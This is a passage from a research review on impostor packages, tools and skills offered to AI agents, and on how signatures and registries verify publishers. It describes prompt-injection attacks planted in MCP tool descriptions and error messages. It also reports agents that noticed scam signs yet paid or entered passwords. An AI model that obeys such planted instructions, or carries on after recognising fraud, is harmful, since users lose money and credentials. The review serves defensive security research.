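| Self-review | Skill | 40.8% | 33.2% | Prompts without a recommendation rose from 74% to 87% |

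Self-review means asking the model whether the names it gave are real. In the 2024 study, three of four models identified their own invented packages with more than 75% accuracy. With skills, seven models had a balanced accuracy of only 51%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real names accepted and the share of invented names rejected, so guessing would score 50%. The models rejected about 91% of the invented names but also 90% of the real ones. Models probably did better on packages because their training data had years of code that used them, whereas most skills were new.

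A second model can check names better than the first can, if it makes different mistakes. Yuan and colleagues found that accepting only names that two configurations both produced would remove 92.8% of the invented names, but also more than half of the real ones. Raj and Sahu gave their small model's failures to a larger model of the same family, which also failed on about 84% of them.

Retrieval means searching an index of real names and adding the closest matches to the prompt. For skills, the model received ten names and was told to choose only from those. The invented names nearly disappeared, but the best of the four models named the right skill only 16.0% of the time. Otherwise, it usually gave no name or named another real skill.

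Retrieval had mixed effects on the agents' usefulness, although Yuan and colleagues say it made them less useful. It raised the scores of the two weakest models from about 2% to 13% and 15%, but lowered those of the two stronger ones, from 17% to 10% and from 21% to 16%. The models were bad at finding the right skill with or without retrieval. One possible reason is that the list contained only names, without descriptions that would have helped the models choose.

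Restricted decoding makes invented names impossible instead of unlikely. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects when a model is writing an install command. From then on, the program sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a listed package name to zero. If the list contained only flask, flask-login and numpy, a model that had written "flask-" could only continue towards flask-login.

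When PackMonitor controlled install commands using a list of 706,618 PyPI package names, five open models from 2023 and 2024 invented no packages in those commands. It added an average of at most 0.6 seconds per answer. PackMonitor so far covers only Python install commands in a chat, so an agent that gets its packages from a project's configuration file or a skill's instructions could still install an invented one.

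It's also unclear what the model recommends when PackMonitor blocks its first choice. DeepSeek Coder still named 1,648 packages with PackMonitor, compared with 1,847 without it, and another model, CodeLlama, named more with it than without it. Some of these packages must have replaced invented ones, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether they suited the task. The models' scores on a standard coding test stayed the same, as expected, because PackMonitor doesn't change ordinary code.

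### A name can exist without being authentic

The main objection to checking names against a registry is that it stops helping once someone has registered the name. Spracklen and colleagues raised this themselves. When an attacker publishes a package under a name that a model invented, that name is added to the registry's list. A look-up then succeeds, and PackMonitor would allow the name once its list was updated. A new test would also count the name as real, so widespread slopsquatting could make models look more accurate.

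Training can go wrong in the same way. Churilov describes a method that uses the registry to label names as valid or invented and then trains the model to avoid the invented ones. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method labels it as valid and doesn't train the model to avoid it.

A successful look-up shows only that somebody has published something under the name. It doesn't answer the questions of origin, continuity, reference and conduct. An item is authentic if it comes from the party it is attributed to, and a list of names can't establish that. The edit-distance filters that registries use against misspellings rarely help either, because the median invented skill name was six edits away from the nearest real one.

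An existence check would have missed half of the 179 package recommendations that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged, because those names were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu call these packages squats and low-quality lookalikes, mostly because a classifier rated their metadata as suspicious. They didn't show that the packages were malicious or that anyone had registered them to target AI users.

In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four of the package names and found all of them on PyPI. At least one, tabula, is a legitimate package. A model may recommend it for extracting tables from PDF files, but it formats tables as plain text, and its author last updated it in November 2012. The PDF tool is called tabula-py. The user gets the wrong software even though nobody is impersonating anyone, and both an existence check and a malware scan would pass the package.

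An existence check can also reject a correct answer. A program that looks up the import name "cv2" on PyPI may not find it, even if the code works, because the package that provides it is called opencv-python. Raj and Sahu use a short table that matches import names to package names, but consult it only when the import name is missing from the registry. If someone registered that name, their detector would examine the newly registered package instead of assuming that the user meant the well-known one.

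For names that do exist, the detector relies on metadata, and 82% of its signal comes from the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub project. Uploaders can fake most metadata, so the detector would mostly catch careless impostors. It could also flag a legitimate package by a single developer who never added a link.

Spracklen and colleagues suggest a list of known good packages, chosen for example by popularity, as a better filter than the whole registry. PackMonitor could use such a list without changing its method. Eriksen's react-codeshift is now on npm, so a filter based on the full registry would accept it, while a curated list would presumably leave it out. But someone has to keep the list up to date, and a developer who needs a new or obscure package has to get it added first.

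## Tests of whether agents notice an impostor

If a fake passes a name check, an agent may still notice it when choosing among installed tools or opening a web page. Researchers have tested both situations, mostly with tools and sites they built themselves.

### What the model sees when it picks a tool

The model picks a tool by its name and description, which the tool's own server supplies, and the host then calls it. Neither step verifies who made the tool. The model can judge whether a description suits the task, but a copied description suits it as well as the original. The result may not reveal the impostor either, since a fake like postmark-mcp also does the job properly.

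*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how copied descriptions affect which tool a program chooses. The test used real tools with stored responses and added fakes with the same descriptions but altered results. With eight fakes beside each original, programs that chose by description did about as well as a random guess, which is right one time in nine. A program that compared each tool's responses with a trusted earlier record chose correctly in 95.6% of cases. However, someone has to make that record before a fake is swapped in, and a fake that returns the right answers while sending the user's data elsewhere would still pass.

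An agent can score well on its tasks even when a tool has been swapped. In one trial, replaced tools fed corrupted results into 15 of 16 tasks. Checking the responses reduced that to nine, but the agent's success score was the same both times. A change in behaviour doesn't prove that a tool is fake, though. Chen and colleagues also re-tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, and seven began to respond differently even though the researchers had pinned their versions.

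### What the hosts check

Li and Gao examined whether hosts catch problems that models miss. They ran Cursor, Windsurf and Cline with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4, the only one of the three it supported. They tested each of these ten pairings five times. They planted instructions in a tool's description or error messages, gave two tools the same name, and removed a server whose tools still appeared in an earlier conversation. They compared the model's choices with the calls the host made.

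None of the four hosts checked that the chosen tool still existed. When the model picked a removed tool from the conversation history, the host still tried to call it. Only Claude Desktop checked the values in a call. It sometimes blocked a suspicious call and displayed a message about its usage policy, but sometimes it displayed the message and made the call anyway.

Results for the same model also varied by host. Descriptions written to make Claude Sonnet 4 misuse a tool from a connected server worked in one of five runs on Claude Desktop and in three or four of five on the other hosts. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Li and Gao present their results as evidence that the attacks are possible, not as estimates of how often they succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the planted instructions as abnormal but still followed them.

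GPT-4o came out in 2024 and the other two models in the first half of 2025. *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer test, updated in February 2026, that ran each attack 15 times on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and Cursor. In the prompt-injection test, planted instructions never worked on Claude Desktop and always worked on Cursor, so a result from one host doesn't reliably predict the result on another. But resisting planted instructions is a different skill from recognising an impostor, which may contain no such instructions.

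### Praise and position in the list

If descriptions can't show who made a tool, agents may choose based on other features of the listing. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave models a request and two tool listings and required them to call one of the tools. Adding four kinds of praise to a listing, such as calling the tool "world-class", raised the tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. Adding a checkable specification helped about as much as adding a single superlative. When the two listings were identical, models picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

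Neither model ever picked a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when the tool's numeric limit was too small for the job, GPT-5.4-nano picked it 51% of the time with praise, up from 16% without.

Wang tested advertising, not impersonation, so the results don't show that a model would choose an impostor over a brand the user had named. They do suggest that an impostor could gain an advantage by describing itself more flatteringly than the genuine publisher does. Both models are small, and Wang treats the main results as provisional until raters have assessed the phrases blind. In a less controlled comparison of five models, sales language helped with all of them, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the second listing over the first.

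Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) also report in *Ads for Agents* that promotional wording shifts agents' choices, but they cite earlier experiments, including Wang's, and ran none of their own. They measured how common advertising is, and in November 2026 found evidence of ads on 579 of 101,363 open MCP servers (0.57%).

*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) tested descriptions designed to make agents prefer a malicious tool to a genuine one with a similar function. The attack succeeded in 83% of cases on average, and people couldn't tell the deceptive descriptions from genuine ones. Asking users to read a description before they approve a call would therefore offer little protection.

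### Fake shops and phishing pages

A web page gives an agent more information for spotting an impostor than a tool description does. In *Scamlexity*, an early test from 2025, the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, to buy an Apple Watch. Comet sometimes refused or asked the user to complete the purchase, but in other runs it filled in the saved card details and paid. It also followed a link in an email to a phishing page imitating the bank Wells Fargo and helped the user log in. Guardio didn't report how often each outcome occurred.

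*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and 53 legitimate ones, and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental or downloading a program. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying, regardless of what it told the user. In separate runs, the researchers asked the same models to look around each site and judge whether it was a scam.

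| Model | Deceived during a task | Stopped and warned the user | Recognised scams when asked | False alarms when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% | 6% |

On sites that impersonated a brand or an authority, the models were deceived in 10% to 23% of runs. Across all the scams, they went ahead in 28% of those that asked for payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. They completed 94% to 100% of the tasks on the legitimate sites, so the more careful models weren't just refusing everything.

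Two other tests from 2026 used older models and had worse results. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, gave four models a user's personal data and sent them to 91 fake sites. Without privacy guidance, the models submitted critical data, such as a social security number or a password, in 54.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 93.1% (Gemini 3 Flash) of sessions.

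*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 simulated office situations, most of which contained a trap. Eight models got average safety scores between 35% and 92%. In one situation, a link in an email led to a fake login page whose address resembled that of the company's document-sharing site. The average score in that situation was 13%. 1Password sells a password manager, and the post's figures are inconsistent. Its introduction mentions six models and 65 critical failures, while the detailed results cover eight models and 287 failures.

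The lower rates in Wu and colleagues' test are not a measure of progress, because the sites and tasks differed as well as the models. Many of the tasks asked for a payment, and the newer models did far better on those requests. Roy and colleagues counted only stolen personal data.

### When an agent suspects a scam and carries on

In 220 of the 492 runs in which Wu and colleagues' agents were deceived, the agent mentioned a specific risk but took the final step anyway. One agent questioned a deposit to a private owner that wouldn't count towards the rent, then paid it. When asked directly, the models identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them. By contrast, models reviewing skill names they had invented did little better than guessing.

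About 90% of the deceived agents that expressed concern cited the user's request as a reason to continue, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Other agents read the same kind of request as a limit on what they could accept. These explanations suggest why some agents continued, but they are the models' own accounts and don't establish what caused the behaviour.

Roy and colleagues also found that suspicion did not always stop agents from acting. Even with the strongest safety prompt, which told the agent to stop and consider whether a site was safe before submitting anything, agents that had called a site suspicious still submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions. In Meller's test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, but on the fake login page it entered the user's password before explaining that the address was a lookalike, so a safeguard triggered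 by the agent's warning would have come too late.

Simple instructions can help. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some sites might be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this reduced deception by 24 percentage points and completion of legitimate tasks by only 3. 1Password's 1,200-word security guide raised all eight models' scores to at least 94%. But the guide explained how to read a lookalike web address, the trick used in the login test, and Meller doesn't report whether it made the models refuse more legitimate requests.

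### What the staged fakes leave out

Wu and colleagues made sure that a sign of fraud was visible before the final step. On about half of the scam sites, they had to add the sign, based on how such frauds usually work. A real fake shop may look normal until the goods fail to arrive, so agents could do worse outside the test.

The agents also seem to have relied more on suspicious content than on who ran the site. Hiding the web address made little difference, and only 3.2% of the warnings were based on the address alone. When the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs. An agent can spot a shop that promises impossible discounts without knowing who runs it, but an impostor with ordinary prices and terms would give it much less to notice. The fake tools and skills that worked like the originals were closer to the second case.

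Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Wu and colleagues told three models that the payments were real and irreversible, and the rate at which the models were deceived changed by only one point. This suggests the models weren't paying merely because they assumed the money was fake, but a model that suspected a test might not have believed the statement.

The evidence on false alarms is limited. With only 53 legitimate sites, zero false alarms is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Roy and colleagues report that nothing leaked on their ten legitimate sites, but this doesn't give a useful false-alarm rate. They define a leak as data reaching an attacker, so the figure may be zero by definition. If it instead means that the agents submitted nothing, then the agents failed to complete ten legitimate forms.

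Wu and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their results can't show whether an agent is safer than the person it shops for. Four of the six models they tested, Claude Haiku and three Flash models, are from their makers' cheaper lines, and the most capable models might do better.

### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of whether agents recognise impostors would use pairs of tools or sites that have the same descriptions, prices and terms and differ only in who controls them. The agent would need some way to find out who controls each one, such as the genuine publisher's website or a reliable registry record. Without one, the agent could only guess, as with Chen and colleagues' copied descriptions. The researchers would record whether the agent looked for that evidence as well as whether it used the fake, and they would vary the order of the options because position alone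 can decide the choice.

Some test items should be unofficial but honest, such as a volunteer's port labeled as such. If a test contained only fakes and official products, an agent that rejected everything unofficial would look very safe. Other trials should offer only the fake, because a user who searches for an official tool that doesn't exist may find nothing else.

The test also needs many more genuine items than fakes. When asked directly, the models in Wu and colleagues' study recognised 97% of the scams and raised false alarms on about 4% of legitimate sites. If one site in a hundred were fake, an agent with those rates would give 97 correct warnings and about 400 false ones per 10,000 sites, so only about one warning in five would be right. To be useful in ordinary browsing, an agent would need a false-alarm rate well below 1%, and measuring a rate that low takes hundreds of genuine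 sites.

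## What signatures and provenance records prove

A copied tool description looks just like the original, so an agent needs other evidence of who released a tool. Signatures can provide some of this evidence, as can provenance attestations, which are signed statements of who built an item, where, and from what source. Both are good at exposing altered files but much weaker against someone who releases their own files under a misleading name.

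### Four conditions

Suppose a mail company called Acme releases a tool called acme-mail. Acme first computes a content hash of the tool's file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so a user can tell whether two copies are identical. But an attacker who supplies both the file and the hash can make them match, so the hash alone doesn't show where the file came from.

Acme therefore signs the hash with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file.

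A public key is only a long number, so the user also has to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a particular person, domain or build system. The authority can issue a wrong certificate because of an error or a break-in. Some authorities therefore enter every certificate in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can secretly edit. Acme can search the log for certificates in its name that it never requested. The log doesn't prevent wrong certificates from being issued, and somebody has to check it to find them.

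Finally, the user needs a rule for which identity to expect. For a file x offered under the name n, with a published hash h, a signature s and a public key k, the full check is:

accept x as n only if (hash of x = h) ∧ (s is a valid signature on h under k) ∧ (k belongs to identity I) ∧ (I = E(n))

E(n) is the identity the user expects for the name n, and "∧" means "and". A stranger who publishes "acme-mail-server" can satisfy the first three conditions by signing it with their own key under their own identity. Only the fourth can fail, and only if the user learned E(n) from somewhere other than the stranger's listing, because an identity copied from that listing is the same as I.

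Namespace reuse can satisfy all four conditions. If the expected identity is the account name "alice" and a stranger has re-registered that name, the stranger can get a certificate for it. To detect the change of owner, the check would need a permanent account number as well as the name.

PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes a valid signature as proof that the signer had access to an identity when the package was built. It leaves the user to decide separately whether to trust that identity.

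### Certificates that last ten minutes

Traditional signing often failed because publishers had to keep keys for years and users had to find them. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that only about 4% of PyPI projects listed a signature in 2016, and that a 2023 analysis found many signatures that nobody could verify, for example because the public key was missing. PyPI has since dropped these older signatures, which used PGP.

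Sigstore, an open-source project supported by the Linux Foundation, replaces the long-lived key with a temporary one. When a project releases a package from an automated build service such as GitHub Actions, the service gives the build a token that identifies its repository and workflow (the file of build instructions). The build creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. The build signs the package with the private key, which it can then delete.

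The certificate expires after about ten minutes, but the signature remains usable. Sigstore records the signature in a second log, Rekor, so anyone can later confirm that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. PyPI accepts an attestation as verified only if it includes proof of entry in both logs.

This arrangement makes users depend on Fulcio and on the service that issued the token. Sigstore can't guarantee against a compromised account or sign-in provider, according to its *Security model*. PyPI compares the trade-off to the web, where browsers rely on certificate authorities to confirm which key belongs to which domain. The logs open Fulcio's conduct to inspection, but someone has to check them. Practitioners interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) liked the short-lived keys and the ability to audit signatures, but six raised limitations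 of the log and one mentioned the burden of monitoring it.

*Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) describes OpenPubkey, which also ties single-use keys to existing sign-in services but is designed to need less infrastructure. Docker has used it to sign the official images on Docker Hub.

### Where the first key comes from

Software must already have Fulcio's key to check a certificate from Fulcio. That key is a trust anchor, meaning a key, domain or list that software accepts at the start and uses to decide what else to trust. If an attacker could replace the key, the attacker's files would pass every later check.

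Sigstore distributes its keys with The Update Framework, a design for delivering software updates safely. Several people hold keys for signing a root file, which lists the other trusted keys. A minimum number of these people must sign each new version, so a thief with one key can't replace the list. The framework's files also have version numbers and expiry dates, which stop an attacker from giving users an outdated list indefinitely. *Details on npm provenance* lists updating Sigstore's trusted keys through this framework as a step in npm's verification.

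A registry can also use The Update Framework to sign its own index of packages. This would protect users from a tampered mirror or a corrupted download, but it wouldn't expose a lookalike package, because the registry would have accepted that package and included it in the signed index.

### Build records on npm and PyPI

Trusted publishing lets a project upload packages without a stored password or access token. The maintainer tells the registry which workflow in which repository may release the package, and the workflow proves its identity at each release. Only the registry can see this proof. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that worked on PyPI's system, explains that PyPI can't pass the workflow's credential on to users. An attestation puts the same facts into a signed record that anyone can check.

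PyPI's basic attestation records that an authorised publisher, such as a particular repository's workflow, released the file. It lets users detect changes made to the file after the build, for instance on a mirror, and notice when a project's releases start coming from a different publisher. When PyPI introduced these attestations in November 2024, projects had already published more than 20,000 of them (PyPI, 2024).

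npm's provenance links a package to its source code and build instructions. GitHub (2023), which owns npm, restricted it to public packages built from public repositories. The npm website also checks that the source still exists and displays an error if someone has deleted the repository or made it private. When a user's software verifies a package, it compares the package's name and hash with those in the signed statement, so an attacker can't take a famous package's attestation and attach it to another one.

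Neither a signature nor a provenance record proves that code is safe. npm's *Generating provenance statements* says that provenance links a package to source code developers can audit, but doesn't guarantee that the code is harmless. Signatures and provenance records also don't show how a package reached the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a signed item uploaded to two registries has the same signature on both. Signing therefore doesn't prevent dependency confusion.

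Provenance also describes a build that the user didn't see. An independent party can test the description by rebuilding the package from the recorded source and comparing the results. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried this automatically on a sample of 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io, the Rust registry. They counted a rebuild as a match if the files were identical or differed only in packaging details or in a fixed set of files and fields that don't run.

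Between 53% and 87% of the completed rebuilds matched the published package, depending on the registry. The share for all packages is probably lower, because the researchers left out packages without a linked public repository and deliberately included many with attestations. A mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, since most mismatches had ordinary causes such as unpinned versions of build tools. Finding the right source was the main obstacle, and attestations made that easier, but they don't contain everything needed to repeat a build. The researchers attribute most of attested packages' advantage to their developers' better habits.

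### How postmark-mcp would have passed

According to Koi, the developer of the fake postmark-mcp server published it under his own name. If he had signed it, the hash would have matched, the signature would have been valid, and the key would have been his. A comparison with earlier releases would have found nothing either, since he had released all of them.

The package could also have had a genuine provenance record. The developer could have put the altered code in his own public repository and built the package there. The record would then have shown his GitHub account instead of Postmark's, which would have warned anyone who knew that the package should come from Postmark's. It would also have let an auditor read the added line, but only if someone compared the two projects.

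A list of official packages at a fixed place on Postmark's website would have helped. It could give each package's name, registry and signing identity, and software could read E(n) from it instead of leaving the user to guess. The list would also have to be complete. Postmark had no MCP server on npm at the time, and an entry saying so would have exposed the fake immediately.

The link has to start at the company's domain, because anyone can write Postmark's web address in a package description. The user still needs to know the company's real domain, and an intruder who took over the website could change the list.

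After the incident, Postmark told its customers to apply a manual version of this rule by avoiding any package that claims to be from Postmark but isn't in its official documentation. Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, names one of its npm packages on its developer website and explains how to check who published it. Both companies wrote these pages for people to read, so a host couldn't rely on finding the same information in the same form on every company's site.

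### Signing models

A trained model usually consists of many large files. Signing each one separately would be awkward and would let someone remove or mix files. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format (OpenSSF, 2025) instead applies one signature to a list of all the files and their hashes. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change the model.

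The format accepts several kinds of key, including company certificates, Sigstore's temporary keys, bare keys and self-issued certificates, and these give very different levels of assurance. Anyone can issue themselves a certificate with the name "Meta" in it, so such a certificate is useful only if the user already got it from the real Meta.

Verification can at least force the user to think about the fourth condition. The example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announces version 1.0 of the signing software, requires the user to specify the expected identity and the sign-in provider that vouches for it. A command that checked only whether the signature was valid would have accepted a model signed by the attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter.

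Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature when the model is uploaded to a hub, added to an application, or used in another training run. Google's guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training system. If an attacker alters the training data before the model is signed, the resulting model will still have a valid signature.

Support varies between hubs. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC Catalog, so users there can expect a single signer. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle as an integration, but describes the work there as a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Automatic signing saves publishers work, but a hub that signs every upload will also sign impostors' models. Such a signature can show which account uploaded a model, but the user still has to know whether it's the right account.

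Hugging Face isn't one of the hubs that OpenSSF names. Because the signature is a separate file, a publisher can upload it to Hugging Face alongside the model, and a user can download both and verify the signature. It is unclear whether Hugging Face itself verified such signatures in late 2026. The most recent measurement of signing there predates this format, and *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* describes the rate found in 2023 as low.

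There is even less evidence of signing on skill registries, and no public evidence that skills.sh or ClawHub requires publishers to sign their work. According to Zahn, the checks that skills.sh displayed beside TrojanPony's fake ponytail skill were three security scans, and a scan doesn't establish who made a skill. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) presents a design for a directory of agents in which Sigstore signatures are optional but recommended. Verification includes checking that the signer matches an expected publisher, and each user or organisation sets its own rule for whom to expect.

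### Files outside the signature

The genuine Notepad++ updater in the TrojanPony skills had a valid signature, but that signature didn't cover the malicious file beside it. A signed list of every file, as in the model-signing format, would cover both. If the original ponytail skill's author had published such a list, checking the copy against it would have failed, because neither the updater nor the malicious file would have been on it. But the attacker offered the copy as an improved version from a different publisher, so they could have signed a new list with their own key and passed every check except a comparison with the original author's identity.

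A signature also doesn't cover content that a program fetches later, as the fake Privacy Filter did. With a remote MCP server, the user never receives the program. A web certificate can confirm that the host has reached the right domain, but not which code is running there.

### How many packages have a signed record

Adoption figures differ because researchers count different things. Solarin and colleagues looked at whole registries and found that 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, had an attestation for their latest version. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considered only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. Among these packages on npm, 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had provenance. The results are compatible because registries contain many packages that nobody updates.

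Upload figures also give more weight to active projects. PyPI (2025) reported that trusted publishing accounted for more than 25% of monthly file uploads by October 2025. According to its review of the year, over 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing.

Santos-Grueiro also compared what five registries show about a package's publisher. The package shares in the table are higher than those for whole registries because the samples over-represent frequent publishers, which are often automated.

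| Registry | Publisher shown | Signed or recorded builds |
|---|---|---|
| npm | An account, for all packages | Provenance for 43% of packages |
| PyPI | A trusted publisher, for 40% of packages | Attestations for 40% of packages |
| Maven Central (Java) | A registered namespace, but not the uploader | PGP keys for 99% of packages, Sigstore signatures for 0.1% of releases |
| crates.io (Rust) | An account, for all packages | Trusted-publishing records for 13% of packages, without an attestation |
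| RubyGems (Ruby) | None in the main package records | Sigstore signatures for 5.9% of releases |

Maven Central requires a PGP signature on every file, so nearly all of its files are signed, far more than on other registries. But a signature from an unfamiliar key meets the requirement just as well as one from a famous project's key.

Signatures protect users only if someone checks them, and there is much less data on checking than on signing. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had switched on a rule in pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages. The rule blocks a release if its publication record is weaker than that of an earlier release. The count excludes private projects, so it is a minimum.

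### Comparing a release with earlier ones

If a user doesn't know the right publisher, software can remember the first one it sees and warn if the publisher later changes. PyPI's documentation suggests this, and Python's newer lock files, which record a project's exact dependencies, can include the publisher of each package. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that when an attacker uploaded malicious releases of one project directly to PyPI, users with such a lock file would have noticed something was wrong if the project had used attestations.

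This method checks that the publisher hasn't changed, so it doesn't help at a first installation. If the first postmark-mcp that a user installs is the fake one, the software will record the wrong publisher and warn the user only if somebody else takes over.

The remembered identity must also be neither too narrow nor too broad. Sigstore certificates include the branch or tag of the source code, and many projects create a new tag for each release. When Santos-Grueiro compared the full identity, 75.8% of packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases triggered at least one alert. Without the branch or tag, the figure fell to 13.9%. He recommends matching the repository and workflow, accepting any tag, and keeping the branch for projects that use separate branches to maintain older versions.

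pnpm's rule is simpler, since it considers only the kind of record and not whose record it is. In tests on the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages, it blocked 16 installations. Fourteen of these were caused by one legitimate security fix, semver 6.3.1, which a maintainer had published by hand without provenance. A security check that blocks security fixes will tempt people to add exceptions, and 994 of the repositories that used the rule had already exempted this release.

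Santos-Grueiro then reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone published with stolen credentials. The rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, all from packages with earlier provenance or attestations. But the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past it by adding a record of their own, in most cases provenance from any repository they controlled. The rule checks only whether the package has a signed record, so it leaves out the fourth condition. Refusing any release less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41.

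### Stolen identities and bad signatures

Anyone who steals or finds a signing key can sign anything as its owner. AISLE's *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach* reports that several releases of the real Notepad++ used a self-issued certificate whose private key was publicly available on GitHub, and that the project's updater didn't properly check what it downloaded. In that breach, attackers who had broken into the project's web hosting could redirect selected victims to a malicious update.

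Temporary keys largely remove this danger, because a key that exists for only a few minutes is hard to steal. But they don't protect the account or workflow that requests the key. In Santos-Grueiro's census of malicious npm packages, attackers published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the projects' own trusted publishers. Those releases came from the expected source, so they would have passed even a perfect check of all four conditions.

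Supporters of attestations reply that the records still help after an attack. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, says that they allowed responders to audit the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a Python package. In Santos-Grueiro's account, two malicious releases came through the project's own workflow, and two later ones came from someone using an access token that the project hadn't revoked. The later two lacked attestations, so pnpm's rule, applied to PyPI, would have flagged them. From this difference, the project could see that it had two separate security problems to fix.

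Revoking a key, or withdrawing trust from it, has also long been difficult. The owner of a long-lived key has to tell every user to stop accepting it, and revoking it may also invalidate years of legitimate releases. Sigstore avoids most of this by using certificates that expire almost immediately. But signatures still verify after the certificate expires, including the signature on a malicious release signed during a break-in years earlier.

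Sigstore notes that investigators can use the log to identify the items signed by a compromised account. Chainguard's *Busting 5 Sigstore Myths* argues that this permits finer-grained revocation, in which users reject only those items. Chainguard sells secured software and has an interest in Sigstore's success, but the argument is sound, provided that someone publishes the list of bad items and users' software checks it.

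### Small and pseudonymous publishers

Signing requirements can also exclude honest people. According to npm, publishing with provenance requires a public source repository and a supported cloud build service. A volunteer who builds packages on a laptop can't meet those conditions, and neither can a company with private source code. If hosts required provenance for every package, they would reject one that a careful developer built on their own machine but could accept one built through a stolen cloud account.

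PyPI has made signing automatic for projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub workflow, which produces attestations by default. Sigstore emphasises that maintainers have no keys to manage. This removes nearly all the work for projects already on GitHub, but it gives others a reason to move there and makes more of the ecosystem depend on one company's accounts. The model-signing format avoids this dependence by accepting bare keys, but users then have to find the right key.

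Signing can also compromise a developer's anonymity because the transparency log is public and permanent. npm asks publishers to read a notice about the log's immutability before they start. A developer who signs with a personal email account may permanently link that address to a release, which could matter to someone who writes tools for avoiding censorship.

Signing as a project instead of a person reduces this risk. A PyPI attestation identifies a repository and workflow, so a developer can work under a pseudonym and still show that each release comes from the same source as the last. Users lose little by not knowing the developer's legal name. The publisher of the fake postmark-mcp used his real name, but his users needed to know whether Postmark had authorised him.

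## What registries check: publishers, names and contents

A signature helps only users who already know which publisher to expect. Registries could help users identify that publisher, because they decide who may publish under a name and what users see beside it. They can check who controls an account, who may use a name and what an upload contains, but an impostor who would fail one of these checks may pass the others.

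### Tying a name to a domain

Many users already know a company's web domain, so a registry can use it to identify the publisher. The registry gives the applicant a random value to put in the domain's DNS records (the public settings that tell other computers where to find a site) or in a file on the website. Only someone who controls the domain can do this. If the registry finds the value there, it gives the applicant the matching namespace.

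When the official MCP Registry opened, its names began with the publisher's domain written backwards, so Acme, with the domain acme.example, would publish under "example.acme". Developers without a domain could sign in through GitHub and get a namespace based on their account name.

A stranger can't publish under Acme's namespace, but they can register a similar domain, such as acme-mail.example, and pass the same check. The registry would be right to accept them, because they control that domain, but the check can't establish whether the user meant that domain. Refusing every domain that contains a known brand would block some impostors, but also resellers, user groups and unrelated companies that share the name.

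A domain check can also go out of date. If Acme lets its domain lapse, the next owner can pass the check. Namespaces based on GitHub accounts have a similar weakness, because deleted account names become available again. A registry can reduce the risk by repeating the check and by recording GitHub's permanent account number as well as the name. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, when ClawHub restores a publisher's lost account, staff must enter the numbers of the old and new GitHub accounts and confirm independently that both belong to the same person.

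Some registries combine the domain check with other checks. GitHub's *About marketplace badges* describes a badge for apps whose publisher has verified a domain, confirmed an email address and required its members to use two-factor authentication. Two-factor authentication makes accounts harder to steal, which a domain check does not do. The owner of a lookalike domain could still meet all three requirements.

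A verified name also protects a company only in the registry that verified it. Even if Postmark had claimed its namespace in the MCP Registry, the plain name postmark-mcp would still have been available on npm.

### Official names in the wrong hands

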